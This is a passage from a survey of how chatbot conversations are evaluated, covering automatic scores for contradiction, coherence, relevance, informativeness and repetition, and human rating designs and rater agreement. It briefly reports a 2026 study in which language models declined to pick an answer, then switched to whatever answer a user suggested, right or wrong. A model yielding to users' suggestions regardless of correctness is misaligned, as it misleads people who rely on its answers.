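Nie and colleagues also tried the pairwise detector on single replies, on chatbot averages and as something to optimise, with very different results. In the unedited chats, people had confirmed 381 contradictions among 8,933 messages. The detector found 283 of them but also raised about 900 false alarms. But when averaged over each chatbot's replies, its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the rate of contradictions people found.

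In the optimisation test, a version of Roller and colleagues' chatbot sampled many candidate replies and sent one that the detector scored as consistent. The share of replies that the detector flagged fell from 29.0 to 1.1 per cent, but the share that people judged contradictory fell only from 31.8 to 25.6 per cent. Both rates started high because half the contexts had already led the chatbot to contradict itself.

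### Coherence as telling real dialogues from damaged ones

A conversation can be free of contradictions and still be disjointed, so researchers also wanted a score for order and flow. Few dialogue datasets include human ratings of coherence, so researchers commonly damage real dialogues and train a classifier to tell the originals from the damaged copies. The coherence score is the classifier's confidence that a dialogue is undamaged.

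*Dialogue Coherence Assessment Without Explicit Dialogue Act Labels* (2019) describes four ways to damage a conversation: putting all the messages in random order, moving one message to another place, replacing one with a message from a different conversation, and shuffling only one speaker's messages. *Measuring Semantic Coherence of a Conversation* (2018) also joins the first half of one conversation to the second half of another.

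A classifier can recognise a shuffled dialogue because a greeting turns up in the middle or an answer comes before its question. Chatbots rarely make these mistakes because they produce each reply from the context so far. In ConvAI2, Dinan and colleagues saw one chatbot introduce itself as a professional runner who loves running, then say "i'm not very athletic". Another asked "what do you do for a living?" after the person had already mentioned working on computers. The turns in these chats are in a normal order, so a classifier trained on shuffled dialogues is unlikely to have learned to detect such errors.

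The training labels are also noisy. Two strangers getting to know each other move quickly from pets to jobs to food, and swapping two of these exchanges often does no harm, but the classifier still learns to score the swapped version lower. *Knowledge-based Conversational Search* (2019) allows for some incoherence even in human conversations, because topics drift, and assumes only that they are more coherent on average than random ones.

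Later work has tried to be more precise. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) keeps shuffling as a baseline and compares it with tests of narrower kinds of coherence. *FineD-Eval* (2022) uses shuffled dialogues for coherence but builds separate training examples for other criteria. *Is this Dialogue Coherent?* (2020) has people rate the coherence of individual turns in spoken conversation, instead of assuming that a swapped-in turn is always worse than the original. Collecting ratings takes more work, but it lets the classifier learn from human judgements.

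### Relevance as the similarity of word vectors

Most relevance formulas use word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program computes from the contexts in which a word occurs in a large amount of text, so "coffee" and "espresso" get similar lists. A weighted average of the vectors of all the words in a sentence gives a vector for the sentence. To compare two vectors **a** and **b**, researchers use cosine similarity:

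cos(**a**, **b**) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of **a** × length of **b**)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96.

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) measured relevance as the cosine similarity between a chatbot's reply and the user's last message. The chatbot tended to ignore what the user had just said. For example, if a user mentioned that their grandfather died last month, it might reply "Do you have any pets?" instead of offering sympathy.

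Similarity separates those two replies, but it fails on others. When a user asked whether it often went to get coffee, the chatbot replied "I do, when I am not playing the piano." This answer is relevant, but its similarity to the question was −0.02. "I do, usually at starbucks." got 0.40. The highest similarity, 0.72, went to "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc.", which is barely grammatical. The formula measures whether the words belong to the same subject, but a relevant answer can introduce a new one.

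A reply that copies the user's message word for word would get a similarity of 1. See and colleagues had to block the chatbot from reusing the user's word pairs to stop it from repeating the user. In a blog post about the experiment, See describes a chatbot with relevance turned up that connected "mickey d's", slang for McDonald's, with Mickey Mouse.

Similarity to the last message also can't detect relevance that depends on inference, as in the remark about prison. And if the user has just said "Anyway, enough about work", a good reply may need to be about something else.

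### Informativeness as the rarity of words

Generic replies consist mostly of common words, so See and colleagues measured how specific a reply is by how rare its words are. In a collection of *R* replies, *c* of which contain a given word, the word's inverse document frequency is

IDF = ln(*R* / *c*)

and the normalised version, NIDF, rescales this so that the most common word gets 0 and the rarest gets 1:

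NIDF = (IDF − lowest IDF) / (highest IDF − lowest IDF)

Suppose that in a set of 100,000 replies, the most common word occurs in half and the rarest in one. The lowest IDF is then 0.69 and the highest 11.51. A word that occurs in 2,000 replies, as "fun" might, has an NIDF of 0.30, and one that occurs in 100, as "law" might, has an NIDF of 0.57. A reply's score is the average NIDF of its words.

The formula ignores the context. When a user said they were studying law, different settings of the chatbot produced these replies:

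- "So you are a law student?" (0.183)
- "That sounds like a lot of fun" (0.184)
- "That sounds like a rewarding career!" (0.244)

Only the first refers to law, yet it has the lowest score. The other two could follow almost any news about someone's work or studies. The opposite error is just as easy to produce. "Green" is a complete answer to the question about grass, and "yes" is a complete answer to many questions, but both are common words.

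Dinan and colleagues counted rare words in the ConvAI2 conversations and found no clear relationship between how often an entrant used them and its ratings. An entrant called Little Baby used very rare words about as often as people did. Lost in Conversation, the entrant that people most enjoyed talking to, used them less than half as often.

Khayrallah and Sedoc instead compared the probability a model gave to each recorded reply in its training data with the probability it gave to "I don't know" in the same context, adjusting for length. The training data was DailyDialog, a collection of practice conversations for learners of English. The basic model gave "I don't know" the higher probability 71.5 per cent of the time, although it was trained on the recorded replies. After a search for better training settings, this fell to 4.7 per cent.

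This identified a real fault in the model, but removing it barely made the replies more interesting to people. Raters scored replies to 100 contexts from 1 to 5 for interestingness, and the average rose only from 2.6 to 2.7, compared with 4.0 for replies written by people. A model can stop preferring "I don't know" and still choose another dull reply, which the measure would not detect.

### Repetition as a count of shared word pairs

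See and colleagues distinguish between a chatbot repeating its own earlier replies, repeating itself within one reply, and repeating the user. They detect all three by looking for word pairs that have already occurred, and for the first two they also look for repeated content words. When their basic chatbot used beam search, 47 per cent of its word pairs had already appeared in its own earlier replies, compared with about 5 per cent for people.

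Counting repeated word pairs catches a chatbot that keeps using the same words, but misses one that says the same thing in new words. Dinan and colleagues saw a ConvAI2 chatbot say "i like watching horror" and then "i love watching scary movies", which have no word pairs in common. An entailment classifier might catch this repetition, since both sentences state roughly the same fact and Welleck and colleagues label such pairs as entailment.

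The ConvAI2 repetition counts didn't match the ratings either. Lost in Conversation repeated word pairs more than twice as often as people did and still won. Dinan and colleagues suspect that many entrants had already blocked repeated sequences, so only subtler kinds of repetition were left to annoy people.

The count also penalises harmless repetition. When See and colleagues set their chatbot to ask a question in every reply, it did so in only 80 per cent of them, because their rule against repetition discouraged phrases such as "do you" and "what is" that had appeared in earlier questions. Applying the rule only when choosing among finished candidate replies raised the share to 99.5 per cent.

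Repetition is sometimes the only right reply, as when a user says something like "What did you say?" Moore, An and colleagues (2026), in *NC-Bench*, tested seven language models on conversations containing such requests. Most were small open models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was included. The models repeated themselves in 21 per cent of cases. In 71 per cent of the failures they paraphrased instead, which Moore and colleagues think is probably because of training against repetition. A metric that penalises repeated word pairs would give these failures better scores than the correct replies.

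### Turning the attributes up and down

See and colleagues changed one attribute of a chatbot at a time and had people talk to each version. This gives better evidence of cause than comparing chatbots that differ in many ways at once.

Their starting point was a small network trained on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and replies, then on PersonaChat. They controlled repetition, specificity, relevance and the rate of questions with two methods. In weighted decoding, the program adds a bonus to the log-probability of each possible next word:

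score of word = ln(probability of word) + weight × feature of word

The feature for specificity is the word's NIDF, and the feature for relevance is the cosine similarity between the word's vector and the vector of the user's last message. For repetition, the feature is 1 if the word would complete a word pair that has already occurred, and its weight is negative. In the other method, conditional training, the developers label each training reply with its level of an attribute, and the model learns to produce the requested level. Conditional training controlled questions better, because adding a bonus for question words led to replies like "Who? When? How?", but it hardly worked for relevance.

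More than a hundred crowdworkers talked to each of the 28 chatbot configurations for six turns, and others talked to a person for comparison. Each crowdworker then rated avoiding repetition, interestingness, making sense, fluency, listening, inquisitiveness, humanness and engagingness. The scales ran from 1 to 4, except that avoiding repetition stopped at 3. The ideal score for inquisitiveness was 3, because 4 meant that the chatbot had asked too many questions. The researchers adjusted the ratings for how generous each crowdworker was.

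**Repetition** had by far the largest effect. Reducing it raised engagingness from 2.29 to 2.82, compared with 3.04 for humans, and improved the other seven ratings. The best settings reduced repetition below the human rate. See later wrote that beam search is a main cause of repetitive text and was perhaps a poor choice for this chatbot, so the gain would probably be smaller for a chatbot that uses random sampling.

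**Specificity and relevance** behaved differently. The table shows ratings at different levels of each, all with repetition already under control.

| Setting | Measured value | Engagingness | Interestingness | Making sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity (NIDF) | 0.11 | 2.41 | 2.35 | 3.28 |
| | 0.15 | 2.76 | 2.62 | 3.52 |
| | 0.18 (no control) | 2.82 | 2.84 | 3.58 |
| | 0.21 | 2.96 | 2.94 | 3.54 |
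| | 0.25 | 2.91 | 2.93 | 3.41 |
| | 0.40 | 2.39 | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Relevance (cosine) | −0.09 | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.12 |
| | 0.14 (no control) | 2.97 | 2.88 | 3.70 |
| | 0.44 | 2.83 | 2.80 | 3.41 |
| | 0.67 | 2.42 | 2.56 | 3.12 |
| | 0.73 | 2.06 | 2.25 | 2.63 |

The chatbot replies poorly when the specificity weight is very low or very high. At a weight of −5, its whole reply to the law student was "Oh". At 7, it said "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", which has an NIDF of 0.385. At 10, the reply began "Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino yi hao" and scored 0.719. That is the highest NIDF of all the replies, though the opening is nonsense, so a high NIDF does not guarantee that a reply is informative.

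In the middle of the table, the rise in engagingness from 2.82 to 2.96 is no bigger than the uncertainty in the difference, because each rating is uncertain by about 0.1. See and colleagues were surprised that greater specificity didn't raise interestingness more clearly. In a second test, crowdworkers read two finished conversations side by side and picked the more interesting speaker. The version with an NIDF of 0.21 beat the one without specificity control 75.5 per cent of the time, and the version with 0.25 won 84.1 per cent of the time. See and colleagues suspect that people in the main experiment had partly rated how interesting the task was. Reading a conversation also differs from taking part in one, and a reader may be less bothered by a speaker who makes slightly less sense.

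Raising relevance didn't improve any rating. Before the experiment, See and colleagues had looked at a hundred examples and judged that a moderate setting was less likely to ignore the user. The crowdworkers rated that setting slightly worse at listening, at 3.13 compared with 3.21. The researchers suggest that crowdworkers were less tolerant of slightly odd replies than they were themselves, and more tolerant of safe replies that ignored the last message.

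How often a chatbot asked **questions** had a mild effect over a wide range of rates. People put a question in 29 per cent of their messages. The chatbot rated most engaging did so in 66 per cent of its replies, and the one rated the best listener in 49 per cent. A chatbot that asked a question in nearly every reply scored 2.74 for engagingness, compared with 2.99 for the best, though only 12 per cent of its partners complained that it asked too much. A ConvAI2 entrant may have lost ground by asking too many questions. See and colleagues warn that constant questions might be less welcome outside PersonaChat, which tells people to get to know each other.

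### Why the criteria don't add up to a good conversation

The most engaging specificity setting had an NIDF of 0.21, the same as people's messages in the data. Giving a chatbot the best score when it matches the human average would rule out gibberish, but a chatbot could also match that average by being dull half the time and bizarre the other half.

The right amount of information also changes from one turn to the next. In an example from Moore and colleagues, a user asks about an idea of Wittgenstein's, gets a good explanation and says "Got it." A natural reply is "Glad to help clarify!", which contains almost no information. The bad reply is coherent, relevant and more specific than the good one, but it explains the idea again when the user has finished. Across the seven models, 81 per cent of the failures at this point were further explanations.

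Improving one quality can also make another worse. Khayrallah and Sedoc compared models trained on all of DailyDialog with models trained on a version filtered to remove generic exchanges. The best model trained on the full data was rated 3.8 for coherence and 2.7 for interestingness, while the best one trained on the filtered data was rated 3.1 and 3.3. Which model looks better therefore depends on the rating used. The table above shows a milder version of this trade-off, with making sense already declining while interestingness is near its peak.

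Even with a perfect measure of each quality, it wouldn't be enough to add them up. See and colleagues report six detailed ratings besides engagingness and humanness. Those six add up to 18.51 both for people and for the study's most engaging chatbot, which asked questions in 66 per cent of its replies. The chatbot's engagingness was close to the human level, at 2.99 compared with 3.04, but its humanness was 2.35 compared with 3.35, so none of the six ratings captured what made it seem less human.

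See et al. mention logical errors, unnatural style and poor social skills as possible signs that a speaker is a bot. They also caution that crowdworkers paid to chat as an invented character may not be very engaging themselves, so matching their engagingness scores could be easier than it sounds.

### Longer conversations and current models

The experiments above used short chats, and the formulas become less reliable as conversations get longer. A person who talks for two hundred turns will use most common word pairs many times, so the share of repeated pairs rises even if they never repeat a point. The contradiction score has a similar problem, because it takes the largest value over all earlier replies. Nie and colleagues' detector flagged 5.5 per cent of the messages written by people. If each of those messages had five earlier ones to compare with, and false alarms are independent, the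 detector would flag about two in three messages that had a hundred earlier ones.

Entailment is still used in research on chatbots with assigned characters, where there are only a few facts to check against. *MoCoRP* (2025) describes a line of such work that relies on the data sets of Welleck and Nie. Recent tests of long conversations tend to use other methods. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) runs deliberately chaotic conversations of up to 200 turns, in which the model must remember twelve facts. Another language model grades each reply from 1 to 10 for coherence and correctness. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) describes MultiChallenge, a set of ten-turn dialogues that tests whether a model remembers instructions and stays consistent with its own earlier replies. The leading models of the time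 averaged 41.4 per cent on it.

Other recent tests show that answers get worse as a conversation goes on. This is easily mistaken for a loss of coherence, but a later answer can be wrong or incomplete without contradicting anything before it. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a language model graded answers to real patients' questions from 0 to 100, and GPT-5's average fell from 75.2 for first answers to 59.0 for later ones. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that one model's 5.1-point lead on complete questions essentially disappeared when the user revealed the same question bit by bit, which scores on single replies would not have shown.

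Rewarding consistency can be a mistake. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 language models on medical questions, presenting the possible answers over several turns. Some models first declined to choose an answer, then switched when the user suggested one. They did this in up to half of cases, about equally often whether the suggestion was right or wrong. A contradiction detector would count every switch as the same error, even when the model moved to the right answer, which is what the user needs.

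## How people rate conversations and how far they agree

Nearly all research on automatic scores for conversation treats human ratings as the right answer. Those ratings depend on what the raters saw, what question they answered and who they were.

### Rating single replies

In the simplest design, raters see a fixed context and one reply to it. For the Meena study, Adiwardana and colleagues collected 1,477 contexts of one to three messages, had each chatbot reply to all of them, and showed each reply to five crowdworkers. Every chatbot gets the same contexts, so none gets easier messages to answer. But raters can't tell from one reply whether the chatbot would repeat itself or forget what the user said ten messages earlier.

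The raters first decided whether the reply made sense in the context. They had to say no if anything seemed off, including factual errors. To see what kind of replies would score well on this question alone, the team built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70 per cent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 per cent for DialoGPT, a chatbot Microsoft built for conversation.

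The team therefore also asked raters whether each reply that made sense was specific to the context. When someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" is not specific, but a reply about Roger Federer is. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, while 39 per cent of DialoGPT's were. The team averages the percentages of sensible and specific replies to get the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA), so a chatbot that never says anything specific can't score above 50. GenericBot scores 35 and DialoGPT scores 51.

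People chatting with each other had an SSA of 86, which is the average of the percentages of replies rated sensible and specific. About 97 per cent of their replies were sensible, so about 75 per cent must have been specific. A chatbot with an SSA of 100 would therefore be more specific than people are. When Adiwardana and colleagues asked raters directly whether replies seemed humanlike, chatbots with a higher SSA did better. Roller and colleagues note that SSA might miss qualities such as empathy.

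The five raters often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 76 per cent on sensibleness and 66 per cent on specificity. Some of that is luck, since two people who label replies at random will often match. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. It was 0.42 for sensibleness, where raters disagreed 24 per cent of the time and would have disagreed about 41 per cent of the time by chance. For specificity it was 0.30, with 34 per cent disagreement compared with about 49 per cent by chance. A common guideline is to require an alpha of at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues don't apply this threshold strictly to subjective ratings, because people may perceive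 the same conversation differently (*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, 2026).

Alpha can be close to zero even when raters mostly agree. If two raters each call a random 90 per cent of messages natural, they agree 82 per cent of the time, but only by chance. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) reports something similar for the user's side of its test conversations. For 82.1 per cent of the 421 messages, most raters chose "natural", but alpha was only 0.069. The paper attributes the disagreement to fine distinctions between labels, because few of the disputed cases involved the extreme ones. But the strictest rater called 11.9 per cent of messages natural and the most lenient called all of them natural, so they can't have meant the same thing by the word.

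Raters agree more when the questions are narrow and the raters are experts. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), three doctoral students in health informatics graded replies to health misinformation. Their Scott's pi, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was between 0.63 and 0.78.

### Chatting first and grading afterwards

A recorded conversation doesn't change in response to a bad reply, so other studies have the rater talk to the chatbot. A chatbot that contradicts itself or asks about something it has already been told will annoy the rater. In ConvAI2, crowdworkers chatted for four to six turns each and then rated how much they had enjoyed the conversation on a scale from 1 to 4.

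When raters chat with the bot themselves, they write half the conversation and may not be trying. Dinan and colleagues, who organised the ConvAI2 competition, also let volunteers chat with the entrants on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. One volunteer typed "Bye" again and again, with a "Yo" in the middle. The chatbot answered "Bye.", "What video games?" and "OK.", and the volunteer gave it 5 out of 5. Another volunteer had a real conversation about dogs and gave the chatbot 4. The organisers had no systematic way to separate the nonsense from the serious chats, so they ignored all the volunteers' ratings and chose the winner from the paid crowdworkers' ratings.

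Serious raters also use the scale differently. Two annotators regraded a sample of chats with the top two entrants, without knowing which was which. The table shows their average grades next to the crowdworkers'.

| Rater | Hugging Face | Lost in Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 2.80 | 3.29 |
| First annotator | 2.47 | 2.78 |
| Second annotator | 2.00 | 2.71 |

Both annotators and the crowdworkers preferred Lost in Conversation, but the annotators each gave it a lower grade than the crowdworkers gave the losing system. Comparing grades from two studies with different raters can therefore reverse the ranking.

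Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, found that grades varied so much from day to day that they had to test all their chatbots at the same time. They also had people mark each reply during the chat, and the marks for later replies predicted the final grade better than the marks for earlier replies. People may be grading the end of the conversation more than the whole.

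### Choosing between two whole conversations

Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, tried to avoid these problems by having people compare two finished conversations side by side. The screen highlights one speaker in each, and the rater answers a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" A rater's generosity doesn't affect the choice, because it applies to both speakers. Researchers can also reuse old conversations, which let Roller and colleagues compare their chatbot with Meena even though Google had released Meena's chat logs but not the model.

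Li and colleagues tested each rater with the first pair they saw, which contained a conversation between two people and a chat with a weak chatbot. They discarded the ratings of anyone who did not prefer the human conversation.

Li and colleagues also picked the wording of their questions by experiment. About twenty people per wording compared the same two conversations, one of which involved a weak, repetitive chatbot. When the question asked people to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to say which was more interesting, 86.7 per cent gave the same answer. When it asked which speaker was more boring to talk to, only 69.6 per cent did. That gap is three or four answers, so some of it could be luck. They also warn that high agreement doesn't guarantee that people understood the question as intended.

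To save more time, a chatbot can talk to itself and people can compare the results. Li and colleagues tested seven chatbots this way, and six ranked in the same order as in chats with people. The exception was Hugging Face's ConvAI2 entry, which raters marked down because its conversations with itself quickly deteriorated, a fault that users might never see. They preferred it to the weakest of the other chatbots 54 per cent of the time in chats with people, but only 42 per cent of the time in self-chats.

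### The same chatbots under five designs

Smith and colleagues compared Roller and colleagues' 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot with three others: the same chatbot without its minimum reply length of 20 tokens, a much smaller model, and a model trained on Reddit but not on the purpose-built conversation data. The table shows how often people chose the full chatbot when asked which one they preferred.

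| Design | Against no minimum length | Against the smaller model | Against Reddit training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, and pick the better of two replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Read two chats with people, and pick one | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Read two self-chats, and pick one | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Chat, and mark each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Chat, and grade the chatbot at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

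Roller and colleagues' result that people prefer longer replies by 83 to 17 came from the third design, and Smith and colleagues nearly reproduced it. When each person talked to only one chatbot, the advantage almost vanished. Smith and colleagues think that seeing two conversations side by side makes the difference in length obvious. The side-by-side design may therefore be more sensitive, but it could also exaggerate a difference that hardly matters to someone using one chatbot. They treat a higher win rate as a better measurement because they expected the full chatbot to be the best, but the results can't show whether it is.

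The chatbot trained only on Reddit often gave replies that didn't fit the context. This was obvious to people who were having the conversation and had a better reply to choose, but less obvious to people who read it afterwards. The result also depends on how the turns are counted. The 74 per cent figure comes from ignoring the first turn and counting each conversation as a win for whichever chatbot won more of the remaining turns. Counting every turn separately gives 63 per cent.

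In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) had raters go through whole conversations reply by reply and answer yes or no about particular behaviours, such as whether the chatbot had contradicted itself or ignored what the user just said. The raters practised on three conversations per task, and only those who made few mistakes on the last one could take part. Raters agreed with each other more on most of these labels than on grades or side-by-side choices. The labels were also often better at distinguishing between chatbots. With 32 conversations for each of four chatbots, the self-contradiction label showed significant differences between five of the six pairs, compared with two for a consistency grade and one for a side-by-side choice.

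Applying the final set of labels took about 15 minutes per conversation, while grading a whole conversation on eight qualities took about 3. Raters are also limited to the faults on the list.

### Engaging, human and fond of asking about hobbies

Roller and colleagues asked people which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time (engagingness) and which sounded more human (humanness). Their chatbots ranked differently on the two questions. The table shows how often three of these chatbots beat Meena on each question.

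| Chatbot | Engagingness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 75% | 65% |
| 9.4 billion parameters | 67% | 66% |
| 2.7 billion, trained against overused phrases | 64% | 70% |

The basic chatbot kept repeating the same few phrases. In 100 conversations, it used "Do you have" 110 times, while people used it 6 times in the same number of messages. It used "have any hobbies" 34 times, and people never used it. Roller and colleagues therefore trained a version with an extra penalty on phrases it used more often than people did, which reduced the counts to 60 and 22.

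Raters didn't find the new version more engaging than the original. It did worse against Meena and about the same against people, where it won 48 per cent of comparisons and the original won 49. In self-chats it beat the original by 54 to 46, which could easily be chance.

Roller and colleagues attribute this result to the evaluation. The conversations were only 14 turns long, and raters judged each one separately. "Do you have" came up about once per conversation, and a single question about whether you have any pets doesn't seem odd. Someone who talked to the chatbot every evening would eventually notice the repetition. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it with returning users, and perhaps people don't mind the phrases much. They did collect 100 conversations of twice the length, and the second halves were not significantly worse than the short conversations.

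A chatbot's result also depends on which people it is compared with. The original chatbot was about level with conversations between Google employees, at 49 to 51. It beat conversations between crowdworkers by 56 to 44, but the difference wasn't significant. Roller and colleagues suspect that the employees chatted better because they worked together and perhaps knew each other.

### Developers, users and onlookers

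Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, compared four groups of raters on the same conversations: 46 students who had chatted with the chatbots, 8 students who only read the conversations, 32 crowdworkers and 3 chatbot developers. Alpha between any two groups ranged from 0.23 to 0.51 for overall quality and was near zero or negative for informativeness. Alpha among the crowdworkers was only 0.29 for quality, so much of the disagreement is between individuals and would remain if every study used the same kind of rater.

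The groups agreed more about which chatbots were better and by how much, except that the developers saw bigger differences between the chatbots than the other groups did. There were only three developers, so this could reflect their individual personalities. Grades from 1 to 5 also varied less between groups than side-by-side choices did, which counts against Li and colleagues' case for side-by-side comparison.

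A bigger worry is whether an onlooker can tell how the conversation felt to the person in it. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) reports early evidence of this problem from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition. An expert gave low ratings to 56 per cent of a set of conversations, while the users who had taken part gave low ratings to 40 per cent. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters beyond chance, was 0.13.

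Later studies found the same gap. In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) used conversations in which crowdworkers had acted out an emotional situation with one of four chatbots and then graded the conversation. Three new people read and graded each one. These onlookers barely agreed with each other (alpha between 0.05 and 0.11), and their grades had a correlation of 0.32 with the participants' grades. The participants' ratings also depended on whether the situation was happy or unhappy, while the onlookers' did not.

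Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are much better chatbots. The correlation between the user's preference and the average rating from three onlookers was 0.14 for emotional conversations and 0.35 for conversations about a Wikipedia topic. In one chat, a user mentioned moving house in two weeks, and the chatbot said that was exciting and asked how they felt about it. The onlookers gave the chat an average of 3.67 out of 5, but the user gave it 1. Numaya and colleagues suggest that onlookers disagree with each other partly because they notice different messages in a conversation of about twenty.

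The participants in these studies were paid, and some were acting, so their own ratings are only a stand-in for those of people who want to talk to a chatbot. The gap between onlookers' ratings and real users' ratings could be larger or smaller than in these studies.

### How disagreement limits a score

If people disagree about a conversation, no score can agree with all of them. Müller and colleagues provide the figures to work out the limit. They had 117 crowdworkers grade 200 recorded conversations about films on 18 qualities, with about five raters per conversation. They then estimated reliability, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the conversations and not from the raters. For a single rating this was 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for humanness. If a single rating has reliability *r*, then the average of *k* raters has reliability

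*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With about five raters, this gives 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.41 for humanness.

Now imagine a perfect score that always gives the average grade an endless supply of raters would give. Its expected correlation with the ratings that researchers actually collect is the square root of the reliability:

| Quality | Against one rater | Against about five raters |
|---|---|---|
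| Satisfaction | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Rapport | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Humanness | 0.35 | 0.64 |

A reply-level correlation of 0.3 with one person's rating of humanness is therefore nearly as high as possible, but the same correlation with five people's average satisfaction rating is poor. These limits are specific to this set of conversations, because raters agree more when a set mixes excellent conversations with terrible ones, as Li and colleagues' test pair did, and less when all the chatbots are about equally good.

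Disagreement between raters also limits how well a score can match yes-or-no labels. If any two raters agree on sensibleness 76 per cent of the time, a score that always gave the majority's answer would match a randomly chosen rater at most 86 per cent of the time. For specificity, the limit is 78 per cent.

By Müller and colleagues' own formula, adding enough raters can make up for a weak signal, although they say it can't. Reaching a reliability of 0.75, which they count as good, would take 7 raters per conversation for satisfaction and 22 for humanness. They also found that ratings of many of the 18 qualities rose and fell together, as though raters had formed one overall impression and used it to answer most of the questions. A score that captured only this impression would appear to measure accuracy, trust and usefulness.

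Averaging can also hide important disagreement. A reply that half the raters love and half hate gets the same average as one that everybody finds mediocre. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. On some other turns, the winning label had just two votes, so most raters had chosen a different label from the one treated as correct. Language models used as judges matched the winning label less often on those turns.

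Averaging over conversations hides even more of the disagreement between onlookers and participants. In Svikhnushina and Pu's study, the two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.32 on single conversations, but a Pearson correlation of 0.97 on system averages. The Spearman correlation of those averages was 0.61, and with so few systems, that could be due to chance.

More outside raters would make the average score more stable, but that average would still reflect the raters' opinions rather than the user's. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compares users' satisfaction with the judgements of several outside raters. When the raters were split, the user agreed with the minority about a third of the time.

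## Testing scores on single replies

Raters disagree with one another, so no score can match them perfectly, but most scores fall well short of the limit this disagreement sets. Most correlations between scores and human ratings of single replies run from slightly below zero to about 0.7, and they depend about as much on which replies are tested as on which score is used.

### Word overlap on Twitter and in technical help

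Liu and colleagues ran the study that turned many researchers against word overlap. They took 20 contexts from small talk on Twitter and 20 from conversations in which people help each other with Ubuntu, an operating system. They collected five replies to each context: one that a person wrote for the study, one random message from elsewhere in the data, and one from each of three chatbots. Two of the chatbots retrieved existing messages and the third, HRED, wrote its own. The replies therefore ranged from nonsense to good, which made them easier for a score to tell apart than replies of similar quality.

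Twenty-five volunteers from the researchers' computer science department rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it was. The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the others. The table shows Spearman correlations between the scores and the average ratings, over 100 replies from each source.

| Score | Twitter | Twitter, corrected data | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, single words | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
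| BLEU, up to pairs | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, up to runs of four | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | – | 0.06 |
| Similarity of average word vectors | 0.23 | – | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | – | 0.96 |

With 100 replies, a score unrelated to human ratings will have a correlation above 0.2 or below −0.2 about one time in twenty. On Ubuntu, no score's correlation fell outside that range. Liu and colleagues suggest that good Ubuntu replies contain specific technical words that the chatbots rarely produced. On Twitter, BLEU with word pairs had the highest correlation, 0.36, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.52.

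Disagreement between raters can't explain these results. The average ratings from one group of eleven raters and another of twelve had a correlation of about 0.95. By the formula for averaging raters, a perfect scoring method would have had a correlation of about 0.99 with the average of all 23.

The correlation of 0.36 was also partly an accident. It fell to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words, which carry little of the meaning. Four of the same researchers later found a bigger problem, described in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017). Every message in the data began with a marker showing which speaker had written it, and BLEU had been counting matches that included these markers. In the "corrected data" column, which leaves the markers out, the correlation for BLEU with word pairs falls to 0.07, and none of the remaining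 correlations is distinguishable from zero.

The table leaves out perplexity, which retrieval chatbots don't have. Length distorted METEOR as well as BLEU. METEOR averaged 0.24 for replies close to the reference's length and 0.21 for the others. The word-vector scores, 0.66 and 0.62, differed proportionally less, and that difference could be chance.

Scores based on word vectors can separate chatbots consistently without matching human judgements of quality. Before collecting any ratings, Liu and colleagues used word vectors to score five chatbots. On Ubuntu, a simple language model averaged 0.13 and HRED averaged 0.58, with a margin of error of only 0.003. But on the same kind of data, the score's correlation with human ratings was −0.14.

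### Word overlap when the content is already fixed

Liu and colleagues expected word overlap to work better when a chatbot only has to put a known message into words. Sharma, El Asri and colleagues (2017), in *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation*, tested this on two restaurant-search datasets. The input to their models was a short code such as "inform (food = Chinese)", and a correct output was "I am looking for a Chinese restaurant." The code fixes what the sentence must mean, which limits how it can be worded.

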